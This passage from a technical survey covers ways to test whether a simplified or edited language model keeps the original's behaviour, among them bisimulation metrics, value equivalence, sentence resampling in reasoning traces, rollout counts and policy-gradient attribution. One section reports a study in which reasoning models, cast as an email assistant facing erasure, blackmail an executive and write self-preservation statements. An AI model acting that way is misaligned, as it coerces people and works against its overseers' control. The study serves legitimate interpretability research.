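for every class *C* of equivalent states. Here *r* is the immediate reward, and *P*(*C* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state belongs to *C*. To apply this to a language model, a researcher can again treat the model as the process and its inputs as the actions, with rewards for what it writes. The simplified model may then lose any detail that never affects a reward, including most choices of wording.

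Bisimulation becomes much stricter if the researcher requires the outputs themselves to match. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states under this requirement recovers the causal states, provided the original description contains only information from the past.

Exact bisimulation is too strict to be useful with measured probabilities. If one state leads to a reward with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, it separates them just as firmly as it separates certain success from certain failure. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace it with a distance. A common form is

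*d*(*s*, *s*′) = max over *a* of [ |*r*(*s*, *a*) − *r*(*s*′, *a*)| + *γ W* ],

where *W* is the lowest cost of turning one distribution over next states into the other, if moving probability between two states costs their distance *d*. The discount factor *γ*, a number below 1, reduces the weight of each later step. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the main guarantee, which is that the best achievable total rewards from two states differ by at most *d*.

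The discount factor can hide the delayed effects a researcher is looking for. If a stored bit changes the reward by 1 after 3,000 steps and has no other effect, the distance between its two values is *γ*³⁰⁰⁰. This is about 10⁻¹³ when *γ* = 0.99, which makes the bit seem irrelevant, but 0.55 when *γ* = 0.9998.

A longer horizon makes small errors more harmful. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) proves that merging states similar to within *ε* can reduce the total reward by at most 2*ε*/(1 − *γ*)². The effective horizon is 1/(1 − *γ*), so the bound grows with the square of the horizon, as Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation learning does. The bound is 20,000*ε* at a horizon of 100 steps and 50 million *ε* at 5,000 steps. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 at the longer horizon would require an *ε* of one billionth.

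Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define a distance without discounting through a game between two players. The first player picks one of the two states and an action, trying to expose a difference in reward. The second picks the closest match available from the other state. The first player scores the difference in reward, and the game continues from the resulting pair of states. The distance is the total score when both play as well as possible. It is an upper bound on the difference in total undiscounted reward, but it can be infinite, for example when two states earn different rewards forever.

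Zurek and colleagues also note that taking the maximum over all actions is too pessimistic for judging a single policy (a rule for choosing actions). Other versions of the distance average over the actions of a fixed policy. All these distances are hard to compute for a large system. In Ferns and colleagues' method, doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by more than sixteen, and a language model has far too many possible states to list.

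### Same expected outcome

The most permissive criterion compares only expected results. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) concerns the models of an environment that an agent uses to plan. It argues that two such models differ in a way that matters only if they give different results in the calculations the agent will actually make. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, turn this into a condition on complete runs:

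*ṽ*(*s*, *π*) = *v*(*s*, *π*) for every state *s* and every policy *π* in a stated set.

Here *v* is the expected total reward from state *s* under policy *π*, and *ṽ* is the same quantity according to the simplified model. For a language model, *v* and *ṽ* can be the average task scores of the original and simplified models when they continue from the same prefix. The policies are then the ways users and tools might respond.

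This condition allows the simplified model to use different words and even different reasoning steps, as long as the average score is the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that it also places no limits on how the simplified model handles features that do not affect the score, such as the background of an image. The main drawback is that a researcher has to estimate the average score from many complete runs for each prefix.

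The guarantee covers only the policies in the set. A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. If a planning model gives the right value for every such policy, the best plan under the model is also the best in reality. Grimm and colleagues show that omitting a single policy can break this guarantee, because the omitted policy may be the only optimal one. They also construct a model that gives the right value for every deterministic policy but the wrong value for one that chooses at random. By the same logic, tests of a simplified language model need to include the users, tools and sampling settings it will have in practice.

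### Should the model keep the first bit?

The three-bit process shows how the criteria differ. Suppose a user supplies the first two bits of each group, with the first equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model writes the third. A researcher wants to erase the first bit as soon as the model has read it, so the simplified model would have to guess the third. The table shows which criteria permit this under two different rewards, one that is 1 whenever the third bit is 1 and another that is 1 whenever the second bit is 1.

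| Criterion | Reward on third bit | Reward on second bit |
|---|---|---|
| Same next-bit distribution | erase | erase |
| Same future | keep | keep |
| Distant information, no buffer | keep | keep |
| Distant information, one-bit buffer | erase | erase |
| Bisimulation, every possible second bit | keep | erase |
| Bisimulation, random second bit | erase | erase |
| Same value, random second bit | erase | erase |
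| Same value, second bit random or always 0 | keep | erase |

The same-future criterion keeps the first bit whatever the reward is, because the other two bits must be 00 or 11 after a 0 and 01 or 10 after a 1.

The information criterion keeps the first bit only if there is no buffer. The second and third bits together reveal the first, so the first carries one bit of information about the pair. But if the buffer covers the second bit, only the third is left, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is. The first bit then carries no information about the third, so the criterion drops it. The model still needs the first bit to predict the third, but the criterion doesn't account for the second bit, which the model will have read by then. Measuring the information the first bit carries about the third, given the second, would correct this, but the physics papers use a different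 criterion.

Which details count as relevant under bisimulation depends on the reward. If the third bit is rewarded and the second bit is 0, the original model earns 1 when the first bit was 1 and nothing when it was 0, so the first bit is relevant. If only the second bit is rewarded, the first bit has no effect on the total reward.

Whether the value criterion permits the erasure also depends on the user. If the user chooses the second bit at random, the original model writes a 1 half the time after either first bit, and so does a model that guesses. Their expected rewards match, so the criterion permits the erasure. If the set of users also includes one who always supplies 0, the original earns 0 or 1 depending on the first bit, while the simplified model averages one half in both cases, so the criterion rules the erasure out. The version of bisimulation with a random second bit also misses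 this difference.

### Averages and worst cases over prompts

The user who always supplies 0 also shows that an average over prompts can miss a difference between models. Suppose a first bit of 1 is a request to delete a file, a first bit of 0 is a request to keep it, and a third bit of 1 means the model deletes it. The original model deletes the file in half of all runs, always as requested. The simplified model also deletes it in half of all runs, but regardless of the request. A benchmark that reported only the overall deletion rate would find no difference between them.

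To avoid this, a researcher can compare the two models at each prompt before averaging. Let Δ(*h*) be the size of the difference at prompt *h*, ignoring its sign. It could be a difference in expected score, a bisimulation distance or a divergence between continuations. The researcher can then require either

average of Δ(*h*) over typical prompts ≤ *ε*, or

Δ(*h*) ≤ *ε* for every prompt *h* in a stated set.

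In the file example, Δ is 0.5 at both prompts, so either version would reveal the problem.

The two requirements differ when the damage is concentrated. If Δ is the change in the probability of a harmful action, an average of 0.0001 could mean a change of 0.0001 at every prompt, or a change from 0 to 1 at one prompt in 10,000. If users send typical prompts, both cases produce the same number of extra harmful actions. But in the second case, an attacker who finds a bad prompt can use it every time. Grimm and colleagues similarly point out that with an infinite set of policies, the average error can be zero even though the simplified model is wrong about some of them, and they suggest using the largest error instead.

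Random testing can support a claim about the average, but it is weak evidence about the worst case. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent, but the test may have missed the worst prompt. A worst-case claim needs a proof, or at least a deliberate search for damaging cases. Bushnaq and colleagues' search for damaging combinations of removals showed that such searches can greatly change the result.

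A worst-case requirement over every possible prompt is usually too strict, because almost any detail will matter for some prompt, such as a request to repeat the conversation word for word. A more practical requirement covers only a limited set of situations, for example those in which an agent can delete files, send messages or spend money. The researcher then has to justify the choice of situations.

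### Which outcomes to protect

A criterion based on one outcome can miss details that affect only other outcomes. If a researcher scores a coding agent only by the share of tests its code passes, an instruction not to upload the user's data may have no effect on the score. A simplified model could lose the instruction, upload the data and still satisfy the value criterion exactly. Bisimulation would fail in the same way, because it uses the same rewards. Adding a score for uploads would fix this case, but the criterion could still miss instructions that prevent harms nobody has thought to list.

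Adding outcomes to the list gives more protection against unforeseen harms, but it can only reduce the detail that the researcher may discard. If the list included every possible event in a run, matching the expected scores would mean matching the probability of every continuation, which is the same-future criterion.

A reasonable way to start deciding whether a particular detail matters is to list outcomes, including the most concerning harms, and compare the two models on them at each prompt. The KL divergence over whole runs can then help detect changes that the list does not cover. A large divergence may come from harmless differences in wording, so someone has to examine the runs where the models differ. A small value is reassuring only if the total over the run is small enough for Pinsker's inequality to tightly limit how much the probability of any outcome, listed or not, can differ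 between the models.

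## Measuring influence on a reasoning trace by resampling

To compare two models' outcomes at one prompt, a researcher needs to know how often each outcome occurs, which requires more than a single run. Researchers usually estimate these frequencies by resampling. They fix a prefix, make one change, and sample many rollouts with the change and many without it. If 70 of 100 rollouts reach the right answer without the change and 50 of 100 do with it, the change lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Published studies mostly use resampling to test sentences in a chain of reasoning, but the same steps apply to an internal edit.

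### Three ways to score a sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time, because resampling can measure little when the answer hardly varies. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution. The 20 traces had an average of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues scored each sentence in three ways:

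- For forced-answer importance, they interrupted the model and added words that made it state a final answer at once. They did this 100 times before the sentence and 100 times after it, and computed the KL divergence between the two sets of answers.
- For resampling importance, they let the model finish its reasoning. One set of 100 rollouts started just before the sentence, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place, and the other set started just after it. The score is again the KL divergence between the final answers.
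- For counterfactual importance, they also discarded rollouts in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one. They compared meanings with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a vector, and kept only replacements whose similarity to the original was below 0.8, the median in their data.

Forced answers understate the influence of early decisions. Suppose the answer depends on a calculation that the model always carries out near the end. Every answer forced before that point is wrong, so the method attributes all the influence to the calculation and none to the decision to attempt it. Resampling avoids this problem, but it can understate a sentence's influence when the model usually writes nearly the same sentence again. If that happens in 90 of 100 rollouts, the two sets of rollouts will be almost alike, even if the other 10 turned out very differently. The similarity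 filter addresses this problem.

Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems.

In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It multiplied five digits by four and got 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. Rollout accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. Forced answers did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion. Sentence 13 is the sentence-level counterpart of a divergent token.

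### Does a per-token score predict the result?

Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to measure how much each sentence influenced each later one. They compared how often the later sentence, or one close in meaning, appeared in rollouts that kept the earlier sentence and in rollouts that replaced it. For example, the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" made a later decision to recheck every step 32 percentage points more likely.

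Their second method used a per-token score on fixed text. They prevented all later tokens from attending to a sentence, in every layer and head, and computed the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without this masking. They then averaged the logarithm of the divergence over the tokens of each later sentence. This takes much less compute than resampling and resembles the scores researchers use to judge internal edits.

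The two methods agreed only weakly. Their results were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.27). For pairs of sentences fewer than five sentences apart, it was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40). Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because the resampling results contain noise and the methods measure partly different things. But someone who used the per-token score to decide which links between sentences to ignore would probably ignore many that strongly affect the later text.

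Noise can explain only part of the gap unless it is extreme. With 100 rollouts in each set, an estimated difference in probability has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, or more if the filter removes many rollouts. This random error pulls a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in the resampling results were real, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.20 to 0.20/√0.5, or 0.28. Noise in those results could reduce a perfect correlation to 0.20 only if about 4 percent (0.20²) of the variation were real. The same calculation gives 12 percent for the nearby sentences. These formulas are approximate for rank correlations, and the share of the variation that is real is unknown.

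Another part of the gap arises because blocking attention on fixed text measures a sentence's direct effect, while resampling measures its total effect, including any effect through the sentences in between. In the base-16 example, sentence 13 led to a formula in sentence 19 and a decimal value in sentence 33. If attention from sentence 34 to sentence 13 is blocked, the model can still read the decimal value, so the per-token score shows almost no effect. In a rollout without sentence 13, the formula and the decimal value might never appear. The two methods agree better for nearby sentences, perhaps because fewer steps separate them. The total effect is more useful for judging a simplified model, because that model has to continue from its own text.

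The correlation also compares scores for two different changes, because one method hides a sentence and the other replaces it. Blocking all attention to a sentence may also push the network into states it would never normally reach. A cleaner experiment would apply the same block during rollouts and compare the change in results with the per-token score.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, improved on the fixed-text approach. They delete one sentence at a time and measure how the average log probability of every later sentence changes. On GSM8K, their scores were up to 15 to 30 percent better than those from blocking attention, judged by how well they matched the model's behavior when parts of the text were removed. They distinguish influence within a given trace from influence on the distribution of possible traces. Their method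 takes far less compute than resampling. It needs about one pass through the model per sentence, whereas taking 100 rollouts at each of 144 sentences, with about half the trace left to write on average, requires roughly 30 million new tokens.

### Ideas that return after removal

After a researcher removes an idea, a model may write it again a few sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this resilience in *Thought Branches*. To measure it, they resample from the position of a sentence and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is similar enough, they resample from its position and search again. The resilience score is the number of rounds before the idea stops returning. They then recalculate counterfactual importance using only rollouts in which the idea never reappears.

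Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario where a model works as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to erase it, and finds evidence that the executive is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other type. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, removing them changed the probability of any outcome by at most 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

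These values are best read as no detectable effect, because two sets of 100 rollouts from identical distributions typically differ by 0.01 nats or more by chance, unless nearly all the rollouts have the same outcome. In a separate test, inserting statements about self-preservation also had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Macar and colleagues caution that they tested only what the models wrote, and that an internal representation might influence a decision without appearing in the text.

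Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance, but this is partly a result of how importance is measured. A rollout that never mentions a plan to threaten the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, so keeping only such rollouts selects for a different outcome, regardless of how much the original sentence contributed.

The effect of replacement text also depends on its source. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point changed the rate much more, in some cases reducing it to zero. The model's own sentences did not have this advantage in mathematics, where 32 percent of them had no effect on the text around them, compared with 9 percent of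 the handwritten ones.

Some influences do not depend on any one sentence. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of the trace into a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 rollouts, and repeated this with longer beginnings.

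The share of rollouts that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any particular sentence. Copying more of any trace should make its final answer somewhat more common. But the model also continued the biased reasoning instead of correcting it, even when the prompt had no hint, which is more informative than the rise itself. Hinted traces also contained "Wait" 30 percent less often. An internal edit could similarly make the model slightly less likely to check itself at every step. The effect might then be too small to detect in single sentences or tokens, but it would accumulate and show up in complete rollouts.

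### Replications and criticisms

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, replace KL divergence with each step's advantage, which is the probability of a given result after the step minus the probability before it. They estimate each probability from 50 rollouts. They object that KL divergence does not show whether a step helped or harmed, and that it can be high when a step only changes which wrong answer the model gives. They add that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when few replacements differ from the original. Sampling noise makes this worse, because it can only raise the estimate when the true KL divergence is zero. If the filter leaves 10 rollouts out of 100, the estimated divergence between two identical distributions over two answers will average about 0.055 nats, compared with 0.01 if all 100 remain.

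Advantage can be small even when the alternative to a step is much worse. Du and colleagues prove that

advantage = (1 − *π*) × (success after this step − average success after any other step),

where *π* is the probability that the model writes the step. Suppose the model writes it 90 percent of the time and succeeds in 80 percent of those runs, but in only 30 percent of the others. The difference is 50 points, but the advantage is 5 points, because the model would probably have written the step anyway. Du and colleagues consider this a strength, since such a step does little to change what is likely to happen. But an internal edit might stop the model from writing the step at all, in which case the 50-point difference is the more relevant number.

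Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems and partly replicated the earlier findings. In correct answers, steps that expressed doubt were again among those most likely to change the result. But when the smallest model used its longer reasoning mode, calculations were also among the most influential types of step, and planning was not. The different models, problems or measures could explain this departure from the earlier findings. With the longer mode off, only about 2 percent of the same model's steps clearly changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 points.

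Reading the text is a poor way to find these steps. In one answer, the model wrote that the problem setup might contain an error, and this had no effect on the result. Later, in very similar words, it wrote that the coordinates of a point might be wrong, and the probability of its final answer rose from 52 to 94 percent. Du and colleagues asked several language models to identify the important steps from the text. The best of them scored about a ninth of the maximum that sampling noise allows on problems like those used to train Du and colleagues' specialized models.

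They also repeated the test on 100 moral questions, using a sentence that gave an expert's opinion as the hint. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the answer in 58 percent of responses without the hint, compared with 15 percent with it. Here the hint stayed in the prompt, so it had often settled the answer before the reasoning began. In both studies, looking for a decisive sentence would have missed most of the hint's influence.

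### How many rollouts are enough?

The number of rollouts needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. If both success rates are near *p* and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *δ* at the usual 5 percent significance level, each condition needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

rollouts. The table gives results for a success rate near 50 percent, where outcomes vary most.

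| Change to detect | Rollouts per condition |
|---|---|
| 28 points | 50 |
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | about 39,000 |

The 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used at each sentence can reliably detect only large effects. Detecting a change of a given size takes fewer rollouts when the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. For example, about 430 rollouts per condition are enough to detect a change from 10 to 5 percent.

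Some dangerous changes are easy to detect. In the earlier example, where harmful actions fell from 10 to 0.1 percent of runs, about 80 rollouts from each model would usually reveal the difference.

Showing that harm is absent takes longer. If an event has probability *p* in each rollout, the chance of not seeing it in *n* rollouts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A researcher who sees no deleted files in 100 rollouts can therefore say only that the rate is probably below 3 percent.

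Testing hundreds of steps separately produces many false alarms. Du and colleagues randomly split their rollouts in half and checked whether effects found in one half reappeared in the other. When they tested each step by itself, only 10 to 36 percent of the effects reappeared. They then divided each trace into stretches where the success rate stayed roughly constant and combined the rollouts within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a 10-point change in most cases. Of the effects found this way, 97 to 99 percent reappeared.

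This method detects lasting jumps and can mistake a gradual change for one. In simulations where the success rate rose steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81 percent of the time. It could make the same error with the slow influence of hints in Macar and colleagues' experiment.

Adding rollouts at one prefix also gives no information about other prefixes. To estimate average performance, testing more problems with fewer rollouts each can be better. In a resume-screening experiment, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces per resume variant and took only one new rollout from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the effects within each group. This gives a precise estimate for a type of sentence but not for any individual sentence.

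### Testing an internal edit

Bogdan and colleagues judged one kind of internal edit by using complete runs. They had found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones where the model makes plans or expresses doubt, and they removed these heads from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. Each version of the model attempted each of 32 problems 16 times.

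| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without the selected heads | Accuracy without the control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads removed, the difference between the two versions was statistically significant. Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that long traces give the model many chances to correct errors. The baseline of 64.1 percent has a confidence interval of about 8 points on either side, compared with about 4 for 512 runs of a single problem. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from differences between the problems, and more runs on the same 32 would not remove it.

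Whole-run accuracy does not show where an edit reduces accuracy. Resampling from a prefix can help, because the researcher can choose either the original or the simplified model to process the prefix and either one to continue it, which gives four conditions. The two models are versions of the same network, so either can usually continue from the other's stored activations.

| Stored activations for the prefix | Model that writes the rollout | Effect, compared with the first row |
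|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | None |
| Simplified | Original | Loss of stored information |
| Original | Simplified | Changes to later computation |
| Simplified | Simplified | Total effect |

In the earlier process with three-bit groups, the effect of erasing the first bit from the stored activations would appear in the second row. The effect of rounding the running state in Nemotron-Nano would probably appear mostly in the third. The fourth row shows the effect of using the simplified model for everything, which may differ from the sum of the other two effects because one kind of damage can hide or worsen the other.

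An internal edit does not require a similarity filter, because the researcher knows which rollouts include it. It can also stay active throughout a rollout, so the model cannot undo it by writing the same sentence again. Other parts of the network may still compensate, but they would also do so in normal use.

Some prefixes should come from points where the outcome is still open, because an edit can do little visible harm where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Others should cover situations where the original model never takes a harmful action, because the simplified model might take one. Some should also come from the simplified model's own runs, as in the search for divergent tokens.

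The researcher then computes the difference in results at each prefix. Averaging the sizes of these differences, as the previous section suggested, biases the estimate upward. If two identical models each succeed half the time, their measured success rates over 100 rollouts each will differ by 5.6 percentage points on average, ignoring sign. A simple control is to compare two independent sets of rollouts from the original model. Only the excess over that baseline is evidence that the edit changed anything.

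### Matched random seeds

Part of the difference between two sets of rollouts is luck, and matching the random numbers can remove some of it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, use the coupling method described earlier to compare two models' scores. Each model still produces every text with its usual probability, so the expected difference in scores stays the same. But the variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance between the two models' scores:

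variance with matched seeds = variance with independent seeds − 2 × covariance.

If both models succeed half the time and their results correlate at *c*, the number of rollouts needed falls by a fraction *c*. With a correlation of 0.75, detecting a 5-point change takes about 400 rollouts per model instead of 1,600. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40 percent fewer samples when they compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions. They needed up to 75 percent fewer for more similar models, and essentially no fewer for very different ones.

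A simplified model is often very similar to the original, which makes it a good candidate for matched seeds. But most of these savings came from short tasks, including multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer. In a long rollout, the two models' texts will probably diverge at some point. The same random numbers then apply to different prefixes, and the correlation may fade. Matching the seeds adds no computation, so a researcher can measure the correlation in a small trial. The gain should be largest when the rollouts start shortly before the decision of interest.

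Matched seeds are suitable for estimating a difference in averages but not for counting how many individual results changed. Suppose two models each choose between two options, and one chooses correctly with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.6. Their results differ in 10 percent of pairs with matched seeds and in 50 percent with independent seeds. The difference in success rates is 10 points either way, so only the count depends on how the researcher pairs the runs.

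Matching is possible even if nobody saved the random numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw random numbers that are consistent with a text the model has already written, then reuse them after an internal edit. A researcher can then ask how a recorded failure might have gone with the edit in place. For an agent, the environment's randomness has to match too. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) use a simulator to infer that randomness from the recorded run.

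## Attributing a run's outcome to internal components

Resampling can test one edit, but a researcher often wants to know which of thousands of components matter. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 attention heads. Removing each in turn and sampling 392 rollouts for each, enough to detect a 10-point change, would take about 750,000 rollouts, or more than 3 billion tokens at the length of the traces Bogdan and colleagues studied. Most single heads probably have effects too small for this test to detect. Attribution methods try to estimate the effects of all components from far fewer runs, using a formula that connects changes in next-token probabilities to changes in the final result.

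### The performance difference lemma

Let the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the average result when the original model finishes the run after prefix *s* and token *a*. Let *V*(*s*) be the average of *Q*(*s*, *a*) over tokens *a* sampled from the original model after *s*. The advantage is *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*).

Now let the simplified model write a complete run, and record *V* after every token. Each token's advantage is the change in *V* that it causes. If *V* starts at 0.6, rises to 0.7, falls to 0.3 and ends at 0 because the answer is wrong, the advantages are 0.1, −0.4 and −0.3. They add up to −0.6, the final result minus the starting value. The starting value is the original model's average result, so averaging over many runs of the simplified model gives

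change in outcome = average over the simplified model's runs of [*A*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + *A*(*s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)].

At each prefix, let *p* be the original model's next-token probabilities and *q* the simplified model's. Averaging the advantage over *q* gives

sum over tokens *a* of [*q*(*a* | *s*) − *p*(*a* | *s*)] × *Q*(*s*, *a*).

The change in outcome is therefore the shift in each token's probability times that token's value, added up over the prefixes the simplified model visits. Using *A* instead of *Q* makes no difference, as *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) explains, because the probability shifts at each prefix sum to zero.

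This result is the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits Kakade and Langford (2002) with one of its first statements. The lemma is exact for edits of any size. It also covers agents if the value of the last token in an action averages over the environment's possible responses, as in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The formula is exact when the prefixes come from one model's runs and the values come from the other model. A researcher can use the original's runs with the simplified model's values, or the reverse, but taking both from the same model makes the formula approximate. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives another exact version, which needs only the original model's runs and values. It multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give to the text up to and including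 that token. These ratios become unmanageable in long runs. With the compressed model in *VeriCache*, a typical text would have a ratio of about 1/400 after 250 tokens, and because the ratios average 1, a few rare texts would carry most of the weight.

### Two edits with the same divergence

Suppose a model is partway through a mathematics problem and four next tokens are equally likely. "So" and "Thus" continue the argument, "Wait" starts a check, and "Answer" makes the model answer immediately. One edit moves 0.1 of probability from "So" to "Thus". Another moves 0.1 from "Wait" to "Answer".

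| Next token | Value | Original probability | "So" to "Thus" | "Wait" to "Answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Thus | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Answer | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Both edits have a KL divergence of 0.25 ln(0.25/0.15) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.35), or 0.044 nats. If the models' probabilities are the same everywhere else, moving 0.1 of probability from "So" to "Thus" changes the success rate by −0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0. Moving 0.1 from "Wait" to "Answer" changes it by −0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.07, from 67.5 to 60.5 percent. Moving 0.1 from "Answer" to "Wait" would raise the success rate by 7 percentage points, with the same KL divergence.

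For small edits, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the shift in probability, while the success rate changes in proportion to the shift itself. If the second edit moved only 0.01 of probability, the success rate would fall by 0.007, a tenth as much as before, but the KL divergence would be 0.0004 nats, about a hundredth as much.

### Next-token and joint-token patching

Circuit researchers who study multi-token answers also have to choose which prefixes to use. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) defines two scores for a patched component. Next-token patching sums the KL divergences between the unpatched and patched models' predictions at each position of the answer, given the correct earlier tokens. Joint-token patching takes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over the whole answer. By the chain rule, this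 equals the same sum averaged over answers sampled from the unpatched model, with the earlier tokens taken from each sampled answer.

The two sums can differ, as the earlier example with "north" and "south" showed. Sun notes that the next-token score can be computed exactly, while the joint score needs approximations for long answers. Sun used the next-token score in experiments on addition but did not report a comparison with the joint score, so how the two compare in practice is unknown.

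Joint-token patching corrects the choice of prefixes but still doesn't account for the values of tokens. The two edits in the table above would have the same joint score if the models agreed everywhere else.

### A gradient with respect to activations

Computing the lemma directly would require rollouts for many tokens at many prefixes. A first-order estimate avoids this by assuming that the edit is tiny. Each shift *q* − *p* is then approximately *p* times the change in ln *p*, and the simplified model visits nearly the same prefixes as the original. For an activation *h*, the lemma becomes

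∂*J*/∂*h* = average over the original's runs of the sum over *t* of *A*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) × ∂ ln *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)/∂*h*,

where *J* is the average result. Reinforcement learning uses the same expression, called a policy gradient, to adjust a model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient measures how the result would respond to a small change in an activation. Multiplying it by *h*′ − *h* estimates the effect of replacing *h* with *h*′.

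*Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) gives a simple form for the gradient at the last layer. The model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the token's output vector with the final activation. The gradient of ln *p* is the sampled token's output vector minus the probability-weighted average of all output vectors, with the difference divided by the sampling temperature. A token with a positive advantage therefore shifts the estimate towards activations that make that token more likely.

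One backward pass through a run gives the gradient for every activation. But the advantages are usually unknown, so researchers often give every token in a run the same advantage, based on whether the run succeeded. This makes the estimate noisy. Suppose a component changes the log probabilities of 5,000 tokens by similar amounts in random directions, and only one of those tokens affects the result. The random contributions add up to about √5000, or 71, times the contribution of a single token, so it would take on the order of 5,000 runs for the signal to match the noise. Estimating advantages by resampling reduces the noise but again requires the extra rollouts.

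First-order estimates can also be badly wrong for large edits, such as deleting a component. Suppose a component lowers the model's raw score for a harmful action by 10, which keeps the action's probability at 0.0001. The gradient predicts that removing the component would raise the probability to 0.0011, but it would actually rise to 0.69. The estimate fails because probability barely changes with the raw score when the probability is close to zero, and the gradient measures only the slope at that point.

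The problem gets worse in long runs, even if each shift is small. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the exact change in outcome into a first-order term and a remainder. The remainder multiplies the change at each token by the change in the probability of everything after it. If an edit makes each of 5,000 tokens in a successful run 1 percent less likely, the first-order term subtracts 50 times the run's original probability, even though a probability can't fall below zero.

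### Integrated Policy Gradient

A standard remedy for flat slopes is to average the gradient over several levels of the activation, from a baseline such as zero up to its normal value. In the example of the harmful action, an exact average over all levels would recover the full effect. *From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this averaging with the policy gradient in Integrated Policy Gradient (IPG).

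For each question, the model writes a group of three or five answers. A program checks each answer, or a separate reward model rates it. An answer's advantage is its rating minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method computes the gradient of each token's log probability at ten activation levels, multiplies it by the advantage, and averages over the levels. It then multiplies the result by the activation's distance from the baseline and sums over tokens to get a score for each component, and these scores are averaged over questions. The components are either single coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls neurons, or sparse autoencoder features.

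When Li and colleagues set the top-ranked features to zero, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.0 to 28.8 percent. Setting random features to zero lowered it only to 59.8 percent. Removing the top-ranked features also lowered the score on a test of general instruction following, but only from 12.1 to 10.8. This is good evidence that these features matter for mathematics.

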